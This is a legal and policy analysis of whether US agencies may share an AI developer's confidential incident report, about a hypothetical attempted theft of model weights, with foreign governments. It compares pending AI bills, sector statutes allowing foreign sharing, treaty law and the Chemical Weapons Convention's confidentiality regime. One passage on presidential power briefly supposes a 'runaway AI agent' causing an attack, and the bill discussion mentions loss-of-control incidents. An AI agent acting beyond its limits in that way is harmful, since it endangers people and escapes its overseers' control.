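The order requires appropriate safeguards for this access, including confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual property protection, but leaves the details to the framework. It also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If an official ignored the promise of confidentiality, Developer A would have to sue on another basis, such as the Administrative Procedure Act or its own contract with the agency.

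Participating developers may give the government information as well as a model to test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that they could face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It adds that collecting sensitive details in federal systems could make those systems a target for malicious actors.

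The order also set up a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work together to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The order contains no separate confidentiality terms for the clearinghouse. Details of an unpatched flaw may not be an AI developer's trade secret, but they would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

The government finished the testing framework by its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Tucker found that many details of the new process remained confidential, even though the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI (*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework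 for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The framework had still not appeared by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, officials may face a stricter limit than the Trade Secrets Act imposes. If it does not, the lack of a ban still would not authorize a transfer, because an executive-branch framework needs a basis in a statute to override the Act.

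### The White House Accord

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. At the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The commitments are voluntary and concern internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

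The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These auditors may see more of a company's secrets than any federal agency does. But they are not federal officials, so their duty of secrecy comes mainly from their contracts with the companies. The Trade Secrets Act would apply only to information that federal officials later received.

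### Powers to compel information

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President obtain information from companies, by regulation, subpoena or other means, when needed to administer the Act. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose what it provides unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year.

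Suppose that the government had obtained Developer A's report this way and Chinese engineers had found traces of the same intruder in their own networks. The President could determine that keeping quiet would harm national defense because Beijing might blame the US military. It would be harder to determine that withholding the training method would do such harm, since the Chinese engineers would not need it to recognize the intruder.

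The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has a similar clause. It covers what companies submit when they apply for an export licence, for instance to ship advanced chips to a data centre abroad, as well as required reports and investigation files. The Commerce Department must withhold this information from "public disclosure" unless the Secretary determines that releasing it is "in the national interest". This condition is easier to meet than the one in the Defense Production Act, which requires a finding that secrecy would harm the country.

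Neither clause mentions foreign governments. A finding under either would still give an official a good argument that the disclosure is authorized by law, because Congress wrote the exception. A company could reply that lifting one ban on disclosure does not grant a power to disclose, and that the Trade Secrets Act still applies. This reply is stronger under the export law. A confidential message to Beijing is not a "public disclosure", so a lawyer could say that the clause neither forbids nor authorizes it.

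Each clause also covers only information collected under its own statute. So the President could not use the Defense Production Act to release information that Developer A had given CAISI voluntarily. The government might be able to demand the same information under section 705 of that Act, but it would have to connect the demand to the Act's purposes.

The Export Control Reform Act is permanent, but Congress has extended section 705 only for fixed terms. One of those terms ended in September 2025, so any new demand under section 705 requires a later renewal to be in force.

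In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under section 705 that would have required AI developers to report quarterly on large training runs, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the rule never took effect. If it had, much of the information in Developer A's report would have been subject to the national-defense exception.

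### The pending bills

Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Its definition of these incidents is broader than California's because it would include unauthorized access to model weights or loss of control even if nobody were hurt. Developer A would have to report if the intruder had reached the weights, even if the intruder hadn't copied them.

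The department would also hold more secrets than California does. Under SB 53, a developer keeps the unredacted text of what it publishes, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require it to send the department an unredacted copy. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, and the department and the Attorney General could ask to see the assessors' unredacted reports and supporting materials.

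The bill would exempt the outside assessments from FOIA, but not the incident reports. To withhold those reports, the department would have to rely on Exemption 4, and a requester could argue that a break-in is a chance event rather than commercial information. The bill would limit access to the incident reports to "personnel with a specific need to know", which most naturally means the government's own staff.

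State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports too. The bill provides for rules on sending the reports securely, but not on how states must protect them afterwards. In return, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include incident reporting. It is not clear whether the word "new" would exempt the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed.

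The Commerce Department would struggle to use regulation to allow sharing with foreign governments. The bill requires public notice and comment for its rules, which would meet the procedural condition in *Chrysler*. But the powers it grants cover matters such as redactions, protecting trade secrets and sending reports to the states. A court would have difficulty concluding from those powers that Congress had contemplated disclosures to Beijing.

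Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would come closer to covering Developer A's case explicitly. A draft dated June 23, 2026 would give developers seven days to report several kinds of incident, including an attempted theft of model weights that had "a credible prospect" of success. The report would have to contain a "detailed description" and any known attacker, method of attack and failed safeguard. Another country's engineers would need these details to look for the same intruder, and the details are also more likely than California's short statements to reveal how a company works.

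In exchange, this bill offers developers clearer protection. All information they submit would be exempt from FOIA, and submitting it would not waive trade-secret protection. The government generally could not use a report to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. The Commerce Department could share reports with other agencies, which would have to follow the same restrictions, but the bill's definition of "agency" covers only American federal bodies. The department would also have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours if there were an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

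The bill's national security exception does not grant a power to disclose secrets abroad, though an official who wanted to warn Beijing might try to rely on it. Under the exception, the bill's limits on use do not prevent the Commerce Department or another agency from using the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security, and sending a warning is arguably such a use. However, the exception applies only to those limits, whose main purpose is to stop the government from using reports against the companies that file them.

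By mid-September 2026, the House had not voted on either bill. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that on August 24 Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to consider the act in September. The Hugging Face hack had also prompted him to seek added rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Lawmakers who want the incident channel to carry company data could still add a clause naming the foreign recipients, permitted purposes and required protections.

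## When may an American agency give company secrets to a foreign government?

Congress has already written clauses that let particular agencies give company secrets to foreign officials, usually in exchange for a promise of confidentiality. These clauses cover drugs, foreign investment, securities, antitrust and consumer protection. A transfer that meets a clause's conditions is "authorized by law", so it does not break the Trade Secrets Act.

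Congress wrote none of these clauses for AI incident reports. An official who wanted to send Developer A's training method to Beijing would probably need the company's consent, a new statute or a treaty with the force of a statute. An agreement the President made alone would probably not be enough.

### How the FDA got permission to share drug secrets

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows how companies make their medicines, and foreign regulators often want the same information. For decades the agency could share very little of it, because section 301(j) of its main statute forbids revealing trade secrets about methods and processes outside the health department and the courts. Unlike the Trade Secrets Act, this ban has no general exception for disclosures that another law authorizes.

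In November 1993, the FDA issued a rule that let it share non-public information about the safety, effectiveness and quality of products with foreign officials. The agency stressed that the rule did not focus on trade secrets, as the Pink Sheet's *Confidential Information Release May Require Written Authorization* reported. Visiting foreign scientists could see trade secrets if a joint review or training required it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), but the FDA generally could not send manufacturing secrets to their governments.

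In February 2012, the FDA asked Congress for more freedom to share trade secrets with foreign regulators. Peter Beckerman, a senior policy adviser at the agency, told a congressional subcommittee that the FDA wanted to share information about manufacturing processes, not "the secret formula for Coke." According to BioPharma-Reporter's *Trade secret changes critical to regulatory sharing, FDA says*, the agency hoped to avoid duplicating other regulators' work as drug manufacturing spread around the world.

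Congress added section 708(c) to the statute that July. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, sets three conditions:

1. **Certification.** The health secretary must certify that the foreign government has the legal authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. The secretary can delegate this decision only to the FDA Commissioner.
2. **A written agreement.** The foreign government must promise to protect the information until the company gives written permission to disclose it or the secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.
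3. **A permitted kind of information.** The FDA can share details of a factory inspection if the foreign government could obtain them anyway and will use them only for civil regulation. It can share other secrets as part of an investigation, or to alert the foreign government that it may need one, if it reasonably believes that a drug is likely enough to cause death or serious harm.

The word "demonstrated" means that having a secrecy law is not enough. A government with strict laws but a record of passing secrets to its own companies should fail the test. After certification, lower-ranking officials can approve the transfers. The FDA's *Disclosure of Trade Secret Information to Foreign Governments* (2019) lets them authorize a single disclosure or a series.

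Section 708(c) does not require the FDA to notify a company or ask its permission before giving the company's trade secret to a foreign government. The company's permission matters only if that government later wants to disclose the secret to someone else.

The power to warn about dangerous drugs is similar to the one an AI incident channel would need. Officials can warn another government before a drug has killed anyone, and they can include a manufacturing secret if that government needs it to investigate. But the section applies only to secrets that the government obtains under the food and drug laws, so CAISI could not use it to share Developer A's report.

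Section 708 also lets the FDA withhold information from FOIA requesters if a foreign government supplied it voluntarily, in confidence and under a written agreement. If the agreement sets no end date, this special protection lasts at most 36 months. An AI incident channel would need something similar, since Chinese officials might say little if an American journalist could obtain their alerts through FOIA.

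### The European and British commitments

The FDA Commissioner has certified the European Medicines Agency, the European Commission's health directorate and the British medicines regulator. The certifications of the EU's central bodies did not cover national regulators. According to Brennan (2017), in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*, the FDA still needed a separate commitment with each EU country before it could share unredacted inspection reports.

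The British regulator signed its commitment in 2017. In the text, which the FDA published as *The United Kingdom Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency*, it promises to use trade secrets from inspections only for civil regulation. It must also tell the FDA promptly if a court or legislature tries to obtain the information, or if a change in British law weakens its promises.

These promises are not legally binding. The British text and the FDA's counterpart for the European bodies both state that they create no rights or obligations under international or other law, so a company whose secret leaked in London could not sue on the commitment itself. The FDA's *International Arrangements* also makes clear that a commitment does not oblige anyone to share information.

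The FDA's main remedy for a leak is to end the relationship with the foreign agency. The FDA expects foreign partners to report a suspected breach within a day of discovering it, according to its staff manual, *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (FDA, 2023). FDA officials can stop sharing information, seek the destruction of any copies and propose ending the commitment. They normally ask the foreign agency to tell the company about the leak, but the agency should avoid saying who received the secret. An AI developer would particularly want to know the recipient, because a leak to a competitor would probably do the most damage.

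### Other statutes that allow foreign sharing

| Area and law | Who may receive secrets | Main conditions | Company's right to notice or consent | Could a rival state qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs: section 708(c) | Governments that the FDA certifies | Written agreement; inspection details or evidence of a dangerous drug | None before the transfer; consent normally needed for further disclosure | Yes, if the FDA certified it |
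| Foreign investment: 50 U.S.C. 4565(c) | Governments of allies or partners | National security need; approval by the Treasury Secretary; confidentiality | None, but consent is a separate basis for disclosure | Almost certainly not without consent |
| Securities: 15 U.S.C. 78x(c) | Any foreign government, under the regulator's rule | Showing of need; assurances of confidentiality | None in the sharing clause | Yes |
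| Antitrust: 1994 assistance act | Antitrust authorities with an agreement | Reciprocity; equal legal protection; public-interest finding | Notice only after a breach | Possible, but difficult |
| Consumer protection: 2006 act | Foreign law enforcement agencies | Written promise of confidentiality; investigation of fraud or similar conduct | None in the sharing clause | Yes, unless it is listed as a sponsor of terrorism |
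| Pesticides: 7 U.S.C. 136h(g) | No foreign government is named | Ban on disclosure to producers that operate abroad | Consent lifts the ban; the company learns who received its data | Unclear, but its pesticide companies could not |

The foreign-investment clause restricts sharing with rivals the most. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews whether foreign investments in American companies threaten national security, and it may learn an AI developer's secrets if the developer seeks foreign money. The clause, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, lets the Treasury Secretary, the committee's chair, share information with a government entity of "a United States ally or partner".

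The clause does not define "partner", but a court would be unlikely to accept an argument from a government lawyer that China became one by agreeing to the incident channel. The clause also encourages the chair to work with partners on investments that threaten their shared security, and Chinese investment is one of the main concerns behind these reviews.

A newer law on American investment abroad has the same clause about allies and partners, but it also allows disclosures that are "in the national security interest", according to PolicyRisk's *Exemption From Disclosure*. That exception does not mention allies, so an official might use it to warn a rival. The law also explicitly allows publication of anonymized data.

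Securities regulation is much more permissive. In 1990, Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) share its records with "persons, both domestic and foreign" whom it chose by rule, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Under the SEC's rule, *Access to nonpublic information* in the eCFR, those persons include any foreign government. If Developer A had given the SEC details of the attempted theft during an investigation, the SEC could lawfully share them with a Chinese regulator that showed a need for them and promised confidentiality.

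The United States and China have cooperated in this area before. The Los Angeles Times' *Stock Markets Come Closer to Reality* (1994) reported that the SEC's chairman said in April 1994 he would sign a memorandum with Chinese officials that week, the first of its kind between the two countries. FM magazine's *Pact enables US, Chinese regulators to co-operate on enforcement* reported a later agreement under which the American audit regulator and two Chinese authorities could request audit documents from each other. The American side had been frustrated that it could not review audits of Chinese companies, so it had a strong reason to offer cooperation in return.

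Antitrust officials face stricter conditions. The *International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994* requires the foreign authority to offer comparable help, protect evidence at least as well as American law does, and return it when the case ends. The U.S. government must publish a proposed agreement at least 45 days before concluding it. The Act does not allow officials to share the documents that companies must file before large mergers.

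Before each transfer, American officials must decide whether it is in the public interest. They must consider whether the foreign state has a "proprietary interest" that could benefit, such as a stake in a competing company. Of all the provisions in these statutes, this one most clearly recognizes that a foreign government may also be a commercial rival. But a company cannot challenge the decision in court, and it has a right to be notified only if the foreign authority breaches confidentiality.

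The consumer-protection law is easier for a rival state to satisfy. The *Undertaking Spam, Spyware, and Fraud with Enforcers Beyond Borders Act of 2006* lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share confidential files with foreign law enforcement agencies. It explicitly excludes only countries that the State Department has found to repeatedly support terrorism.

To receive confidential material from the FTC, a foreign agency needs only a genuine legal basis for keeping it confidential. The law's "substantially similar" test applies to the conduct under investigation, such as fraud, rather than to the foreign country's secrecy laws. Mary Bono Mack, a member of Congress who supported the law, described it as stricter than it is, saying that it allowed sharing only with countries whose data-sharing law was "substantially similar" to the FTC's, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2012).

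Congress took the opposite approach with pesticides. The U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information* bars the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from knowingly giving a company's data to pesticide businesses that operate abroad, or to anyone who intends to pass it to them, unless the company consents. People who request the data must sign the EPA's *Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status* (2026), which states that they are not acting for such a business. Congress wanted to stop competitors from using the data to register their products in other countries, according to the EPA's *Explanation of the Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status*.

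This ban does not mention foreign governments, but it can still limit what the EPA gives them. The Chinese state owns Syngenta, one of the world's largest pesticide makers, and the EPA could not knowingly give data to an official who planned to pass it to the company. A similar rule for AI would let the US government warn Chinese officials but forbid it to send secrets that it knew would reach DeepSeek or Alibaba, although it would be difficult to prove that the government knew.

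### If no statute covers the transfer

CAISI has no clause like any of these. One could argue that Congress knows how to allow foreign sharing, so it has not allowed it where the law is silent. According to a statement in support of the 2006 act, quoted in Law Journal Newsletters, the FTC could not share information with foreign agencies "without clear authorization".

The history of these statutes only partly supports that argument. The FDA and the FTC needed new laws to overcome secrecy rules specific to them, which does not prove that every agency needs one. The drug, antitrust and consumer-protection laws also expressly preserve other powers to share information. A government lawyer could therefore rely on another source of authority, but would have to identify one.

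The most obvious possible source of authority is the President's power over foreign affairs. The President conducts diplomacy, and in 1936 the Supreme Court called the President the nation's "sole organ" in foreign relations. A lawyer could argue that warning another government about a dangerous incident is ordinary diplomacy, and that the Constitution is itself a "law" that can authorize disclosure.

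Courts usually test claims of presidential power under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. In a concurring opinion that later courts adopted as a guide, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President has the most power when Congress has authorized an action and the least when Congress has forbidden it. If Congress has done neither, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the President's power may depend on the circumstances.

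A government lawyer would say that sharing CAISI's information falls in the twilight zone, because no statute specifically addresses it. Developer A would reply that Congress already forbade the disclosure in the Trade Secrets Act. It could also cite *Chrysler*, in which the Court required a grant of power from Congress.

If Developer A is right, the government can win only by showing that Congress has no power to restrict the disclosure. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the President disregard a statute about how passports described Jerusalem, because only the President can recognize foreign governments. But the Court declined to give the President unlimited control over foreign affairs. The President may have the sole power to decide whether to talk to Beijing, but Congress can probably still prohibit the disclosure of a company's training method in those talks.

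The government's argument would be strongest in an emergency, for instance if Chinese commanders were about to retaliate for an attack that an American company's runaway AI agent had caused. Even then, the President might not need to reveal a trade secret.

Developer A might also struggle to get the question before a court. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The company could therefore use that Act to challenge the disclosure if an agency sent the file, but not if the President personally gave the information to Xi.

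### Treaties and executive agreements

A treaty is a stronger basis than the President's own powers, but only some treaties, called "self-executing", change American law by themselves. Once the Senate has approved one by a two-thirds vote and the President has ratified it, judges can apply it like a statute. Other treaties bind the United States internationally, but Congress must pass a law before officials or courts can rely on them to override domestic rules.

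The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, had not been told of his right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his conviction and those of other Mexicans in the same position. President George W. Bush then directed state courts to comply.

The Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The justices read that phrase as a promise of future action rather than a rule for American courts. They also held that the President could not turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law without Congress.

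Whether agencies could share trade secrets under an AI incident treaty would therefore depend heavily on its wording. If each country "undertakes to notify" the other of serious incidents, Congress would probably have to pass a law before agencies could share them. If the treaty states that agencies may send specified company data despite domestic secrecy laws, a court could treat it as self-executing, meaning it takes effect without further legislation, and as later law that overrides the Trade Secrets Act. The Senate can prevent this by declaring that the treaty is not self-executing, as it often does. For the chemical weapons treaty, Congress passed a separate statute with its own confidentiality rules.

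The incident channel has not gone through the Senate. If the two governments put it into a formal text, it would most likely be an executive agreement, which the President can conclude without a two-thirds Senate vote. Some of these agreements rest on a statute, such as the 2006 consumer-protection act, which lets the FTC conclude international agreements with the State Department's approval. But the FTC can promise to disclose information only as its own statute already allows, so an agreement does not expand its powers.

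An agreement that rests only on the President's own powers has a weaker basis for overriding a federal statute. The best precedent for the government is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld much of an agreement with Iran that ended the 1979–81 hostage crisis. The agreement moved American companies' claims against Iran out of American courts. The Court upheld it partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements of claims. Presidents have no comparable history of giving rivals company secrets without Congress's approval, and the statutes on foreign sharing suggest that Congress prefers to set the conditions itself.

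A federal appeals court decision, however, supports Developer A's argument that the President cannot avoid the Trade Secrets Act just by signing an agreement with China. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), the court refused to enforce a State Department agreement with Canada to limit exports of Canadian potatoes to the United States, partly because it conflicted with a statute that set a different procedure for restricting imports. The Supreme Court upheld the result on other grounds, so the decision is not binding nationwide.

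The United States and China already have a stronger arrangement for tax information. Their 1984 tax treaty provides for exchanges of information, and a federal statute lets the American tax authorities disclose confidential tax records to a treaty partner as the treaty allows. Like most tax treaties, the treaty does not require either country to supply trade secrets. For an AI treaty, the Senate could likewise approve the exchange and Congress could explicitly lift the domestic ban on disclosure.

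### Asking the company

The simplest solution is to ask Developer A for consent, which several existing rules explicitly accept. The foreign-investment clause allows disclosures to third parties with the parties' consent, and the pesticide ban does not apply if the company agrees. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* also lists the company's written authorization as one of the grounds on which the FDA can share confidential commercial information abroad.

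Developer A may have good reasons to agree, because Chinese investigators might be able to identify the intruder or find stolen files on a server that American police cannot reach. The company could allow CAISI to send the date and kind of incident but not the training method. Its consent should name the recipient, list the information and state what the recipient may do with it.

Waiting for a developer's signed permission could make an urgent alert useless. CAISI could instead ask developers for permission in advance, in their testing agreements or on the form they use to report an incident. Developer A might agree that the government can always share the date and a general description of an incident within an hour, but must ask before it sends anything else.

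Developer A can consent only for itself. If its report includes a cloud provider's security plans or another developer's test results, CAISI would need permission from those companies too. Permission does not lift other restrictions, such as export controls. A developer is most likely to refuse when an incident is embarrassing, even if another government urgently needs the warning.

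## How did the chemical weapons treaty handle company secrets among rival states?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires the United States to give data about private companies to an international body whose members include China, Russia and Iran. The treaty limits what inspectors may see and record. In 1998, Congress passed a statute that requires American officials to hand over the data, makes leaking it punishable by prison and lets companies seek compensation. No company is publicly known to have used the statute to claim for a leaked secret.

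### What companies declare

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have everyday uses. For example, a solvent found in ballpoint-pen ink can be used to make mustard gas. The treaty therefore covers ordinary factories as well as military ones. It lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules and has looser rules for other organic chemicals. Companies that handle more than set quantities send declarations to their own government, which forwards information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

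The OPCW also inspects some of the sites. The thresholds and time limits below come from the *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The worldwide figures come from the OPCW's (2025) annual report for 2024.

| Category | Example | Yearly quantity that opens a site to inspection | Longest routine inspection | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
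|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Over 100 grams | Set separately for each site | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, the ink solvent | Over 10 tonnes for most chemicals | 96 hours | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a raw material for plastics | Over 200 tonnes | 24 hours | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many common industrial chemicals | Over 200 tonnes | 24 hours | 4,441 | 137 |

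Makers of Schedule 2 chemicals reveal the most commercially useful information. They declare the plant's location, its capacity, its past output, the chemical's purpose and their production plans for the next year, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's 1997 advice to clients. A competitor could use these figures to judge whether the plant has spare capacity and when to cut prices.

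The rules for Schedule 3 chemicals, which companies make in bulk, are less strict. Each site reports its output only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and the OPCW receives exact tonnages as national totals.

The United States sent its first industry declarations in March 2000 and had sent about 7,400 declarations and amendments by February 2006, according to BIS. The declaration rules now cover about 725 American businesses, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Tracks 725 Firms' Chemicals for Weapons Treaty Compliance*.

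### What inspectors see

A company can refuse to let inspectors in, but the government can then ask a judge for a warrant. During the visit, a team of American officials led by BIS accompanies the inspectors. The company first gives a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors then tour the site with a copy of its declaration, examine equipment and compare the declaration with production records. They mainly check whether the declaration is accurate and whether the site is secretly making or diverting chemicals for weapons.

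The company can often answer these questions without revealing how it makes its products. BIS suggests covering sensitive equipment, logging off computers, planning a route that avoids certain areas and blacking out irrelevant parts of records. If inspectors want to check production figures, the company can let them pick a few batches at random instead of handing over the whole log. But the company has to tell the American team what is secret, because the team won't treat anything else as confidential.

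The treaty's name for this kind of compromise is managed access. The host limits what inspectors see but must make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way. Suppose a company doesn't want inspectors to read the temperature on a reactor's control panel. It could cover the panel and let them test a sample from the reactor for banned chemicals. The test may show whether the plant is making a nerve agent without revealing the best temperature for making the company's pesticide.

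The U.S. Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* adds limits on inspections. They may not extend to research, pricing, sales or patent data unless the treaty requires it. Samples may not leave the country for analysis. The President can refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and can object to an individual inspector who would endanger the country's "economic well-being".

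After the visit, the American officials and the company check the inspectors' draft findings for errors. The final report may contain only facts relevant to the treaty.

The treaty also allows challenge inspections, a tougher procedure in which one member demands a visit to any site in another member's territory. No challenge inspection has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Companies therefore have experience protecting their secrets during routine visits, but not during visits demanded by a suspicious rival.

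### What other member states receive

Rival governments can obtain company data without sending an inspector. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), the OPCW routinely gives members the declarations they need to be confident that others are obeying the treaty. It distributes redacted declarations twice a year, according to an OPCW (2025) note on its secure transmission system.

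Governments label the information they submit "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected". The United States marks all facility information in its declarations as "protected", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of confidential business information*. It can use "highly protected" for secrets that inspectors see on a visit. To choose a label, officials consider the damage that disclosure could do, including to a company, and the advantage it could give another state, according to guidance from the OPCW (2008).

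The highest confidentiality label can cover even basic facts, such as which countries have declared chemical weapons. The OPCW's report for 2024 lists the eight that had, but calls one only "a State Party" because that country wanted its name kept secret. Outside researchers have long identified it as South Korea.

The Annex sets detailed rules for the OPCW's own staff:

- They may ask only for information they need, and may not record unrelated things they happen to see.
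- They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the duty not to disclose secrets continues after they stop working there.
- They may not pass information about one member to any other government, including their own.
- A member gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see its confidential information.

The rules for governments that receive declarations are much weaker. They must protect the information according to its label and explain on request how they handle it, but the Annex doesn't let anyone inspect how they store it. If OPCW staff leak a secret, the Director-General can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. The organization is not liable. A special commission hears disputes over breaches that involve both the OPCW and a member state.

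### The 1998 implementing act

Congress put the main secrecy rules in section 6744 of title 22 of the U.S. Code. With a few exceptions, this section forbids agencies to release confidential business information from the treaty system under FOIA, whereas FOIA's Exemption 4 only permits them to withhold such information. The section also requires officials to give this information to the OPCW or other member states when the treaty and its Annex call for it. Because the law authorizes these transfers, the Trade Secrets Act does not prohibit them.

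A company has no right to notice of these routine transfers. But if officials want to release its information in the national interest, it normally gets 30 days' notice and a hearing. Officials can skip the notice if giving it would harm national security or law enforcement. The Commerce Department's regulations treat the national-interest exception as a way of answering FOIA requests, not of sending extra data to foreign governments.

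An official who knowingly and wilfully leaks protected information can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. The section also applies to former American officials and OPCW employees, but it does not mention officials of other member states.

Section 6713 of the U.S. Code lets companies seek money for a taking, meaning government action that deprives an owner of property. It covers the actions of American officials under the treaty and, more unusually, those of the OPCW's staff. Governments can normally avoid lawsuits by claiming sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent, but Section 6713 rules out this defence.

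The section also reduces how much the company has to prove. The company must produce enough initial evidence that an inspector or other OPCW official disclosed or took its information without permission, and the American government must then disprove the claim. Without this rule, a company might lose because the evidence was in The Hague.

A secret could still reach a competitor by routes that neither the rule on evidence nor the sanctions cover. For example, a Chinese official could lawfully receive an American company's declaration and then pass it to a Chinese manufacturer. Because the official doesn't work for the OPCW or the United States, the American company would probably have to argue that the original transfer was itself a taking, even though Congress had ordered it.

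### An imagined leak

Suppose that Company C makes a pesticide ingredient in Texas. During a visit in March 2027, an OPCW inspector memorizes an unusual catalyst and temperature, then sells them to a foreign competitor. Early in 2028, the competitor starts selling the same ingredient at a much lower price. The case could proceed as follows:

1. In February 2028, Company C complains to the State Department, which handles the treaty for the United States. If the American government alleges a breach, the OPCW's Director-General must promptly investigate. The United States has some leverage if he refuses to waive the inspector's immunity, because the Senate's approval of the treaty came with provisions for withholding American funding in such cases, according to FindLaw.
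2. In March 2028, Company C notifies the State Department that it intends to sue. It must do this at least a year before filing in the Court of Federal Claims, and the court would put an earlier claim on hold. During that year the department must pursue whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers appropriate. The year does not count towards the deadline for suing.
3. In March 2029, Company C files its claim. It shows that the inspector stood beside the reactor and that the competitor's process uses the same catalyst and temperature. The judge considers how valuable the information was, whether it was available elsewhere, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection.
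4. If this initial evidence is good enough, the government has to disprove the claim. It might do so by producing laboratory records that show the competitor was already using the process in 2026.
5. If Company C wins, the US Treasury pays it and the government tries to recover the money. It must impose sanctions on the inspector for at least ten years, and on the competitor too if it knowingly encouraged the leak. These include blocking their assets and ending their access to American bank loans.

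A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the inspector would face sanctions for at least five years, such as a ban on American arms sales. The President can waive these sanctions to protect national security, and might well do so in a dispute with China to avoid a diplomatic crisis.

Even if everything goes well, Company C waits two years after the leak before it can present its case in court, and the competitor keeps the process during that time.

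### Recorded claims and leaks

The best public evidence comes from BIS (2008), which announced after 100 industry inspections in the United States that there had been "no reported loss of proprietary or confidential business information."

That is encouraging, but 100 inspections is a small sample. If each inspection carried an independent 3% chance of a reported loss, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The figure also counts only losses that somebody noticed and reported, and it comes from the agency responsible for preventing them. It excludes any declarations that leaked from a foreign ministry.

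A company may never discover that a competitor has copied its secret. If it does, it may keep quiet, or the State Department may settle the matter during the one-year notice period. The 1998 act requires the President to tell several congressional committees every year which companies claim to have lost trade secrets, but part of that report is classified. So the lack of public claims is much better evidence against frequent, obvious theft than against occasional, careful theft.

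The OPCW's disputes commission offers little more evidence. It held a simulated exercise in 2018 to be ready "if called upon" (OPCW, 2018), and it was still practising on mock cases in 2024 (Melono, 2024). This suggests that real disputes are rare or absent, though neither source confirms that there have been none.

Other kinds of confidential information have leaked from the OPCW. In 2019, internal documents about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public, and an inquiry later concluded that two former inspectors had breached their confidentiality obligations. In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers whom it accused of trying to hack the OPCW's network from a car parked nearby. Russia, a member state, denied the accusation. Neither case is known to have exposed a company's trade secrets, but a rival state might try to get them outside the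 official channels.

### Why the United States rejected inspections for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He said the draft would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

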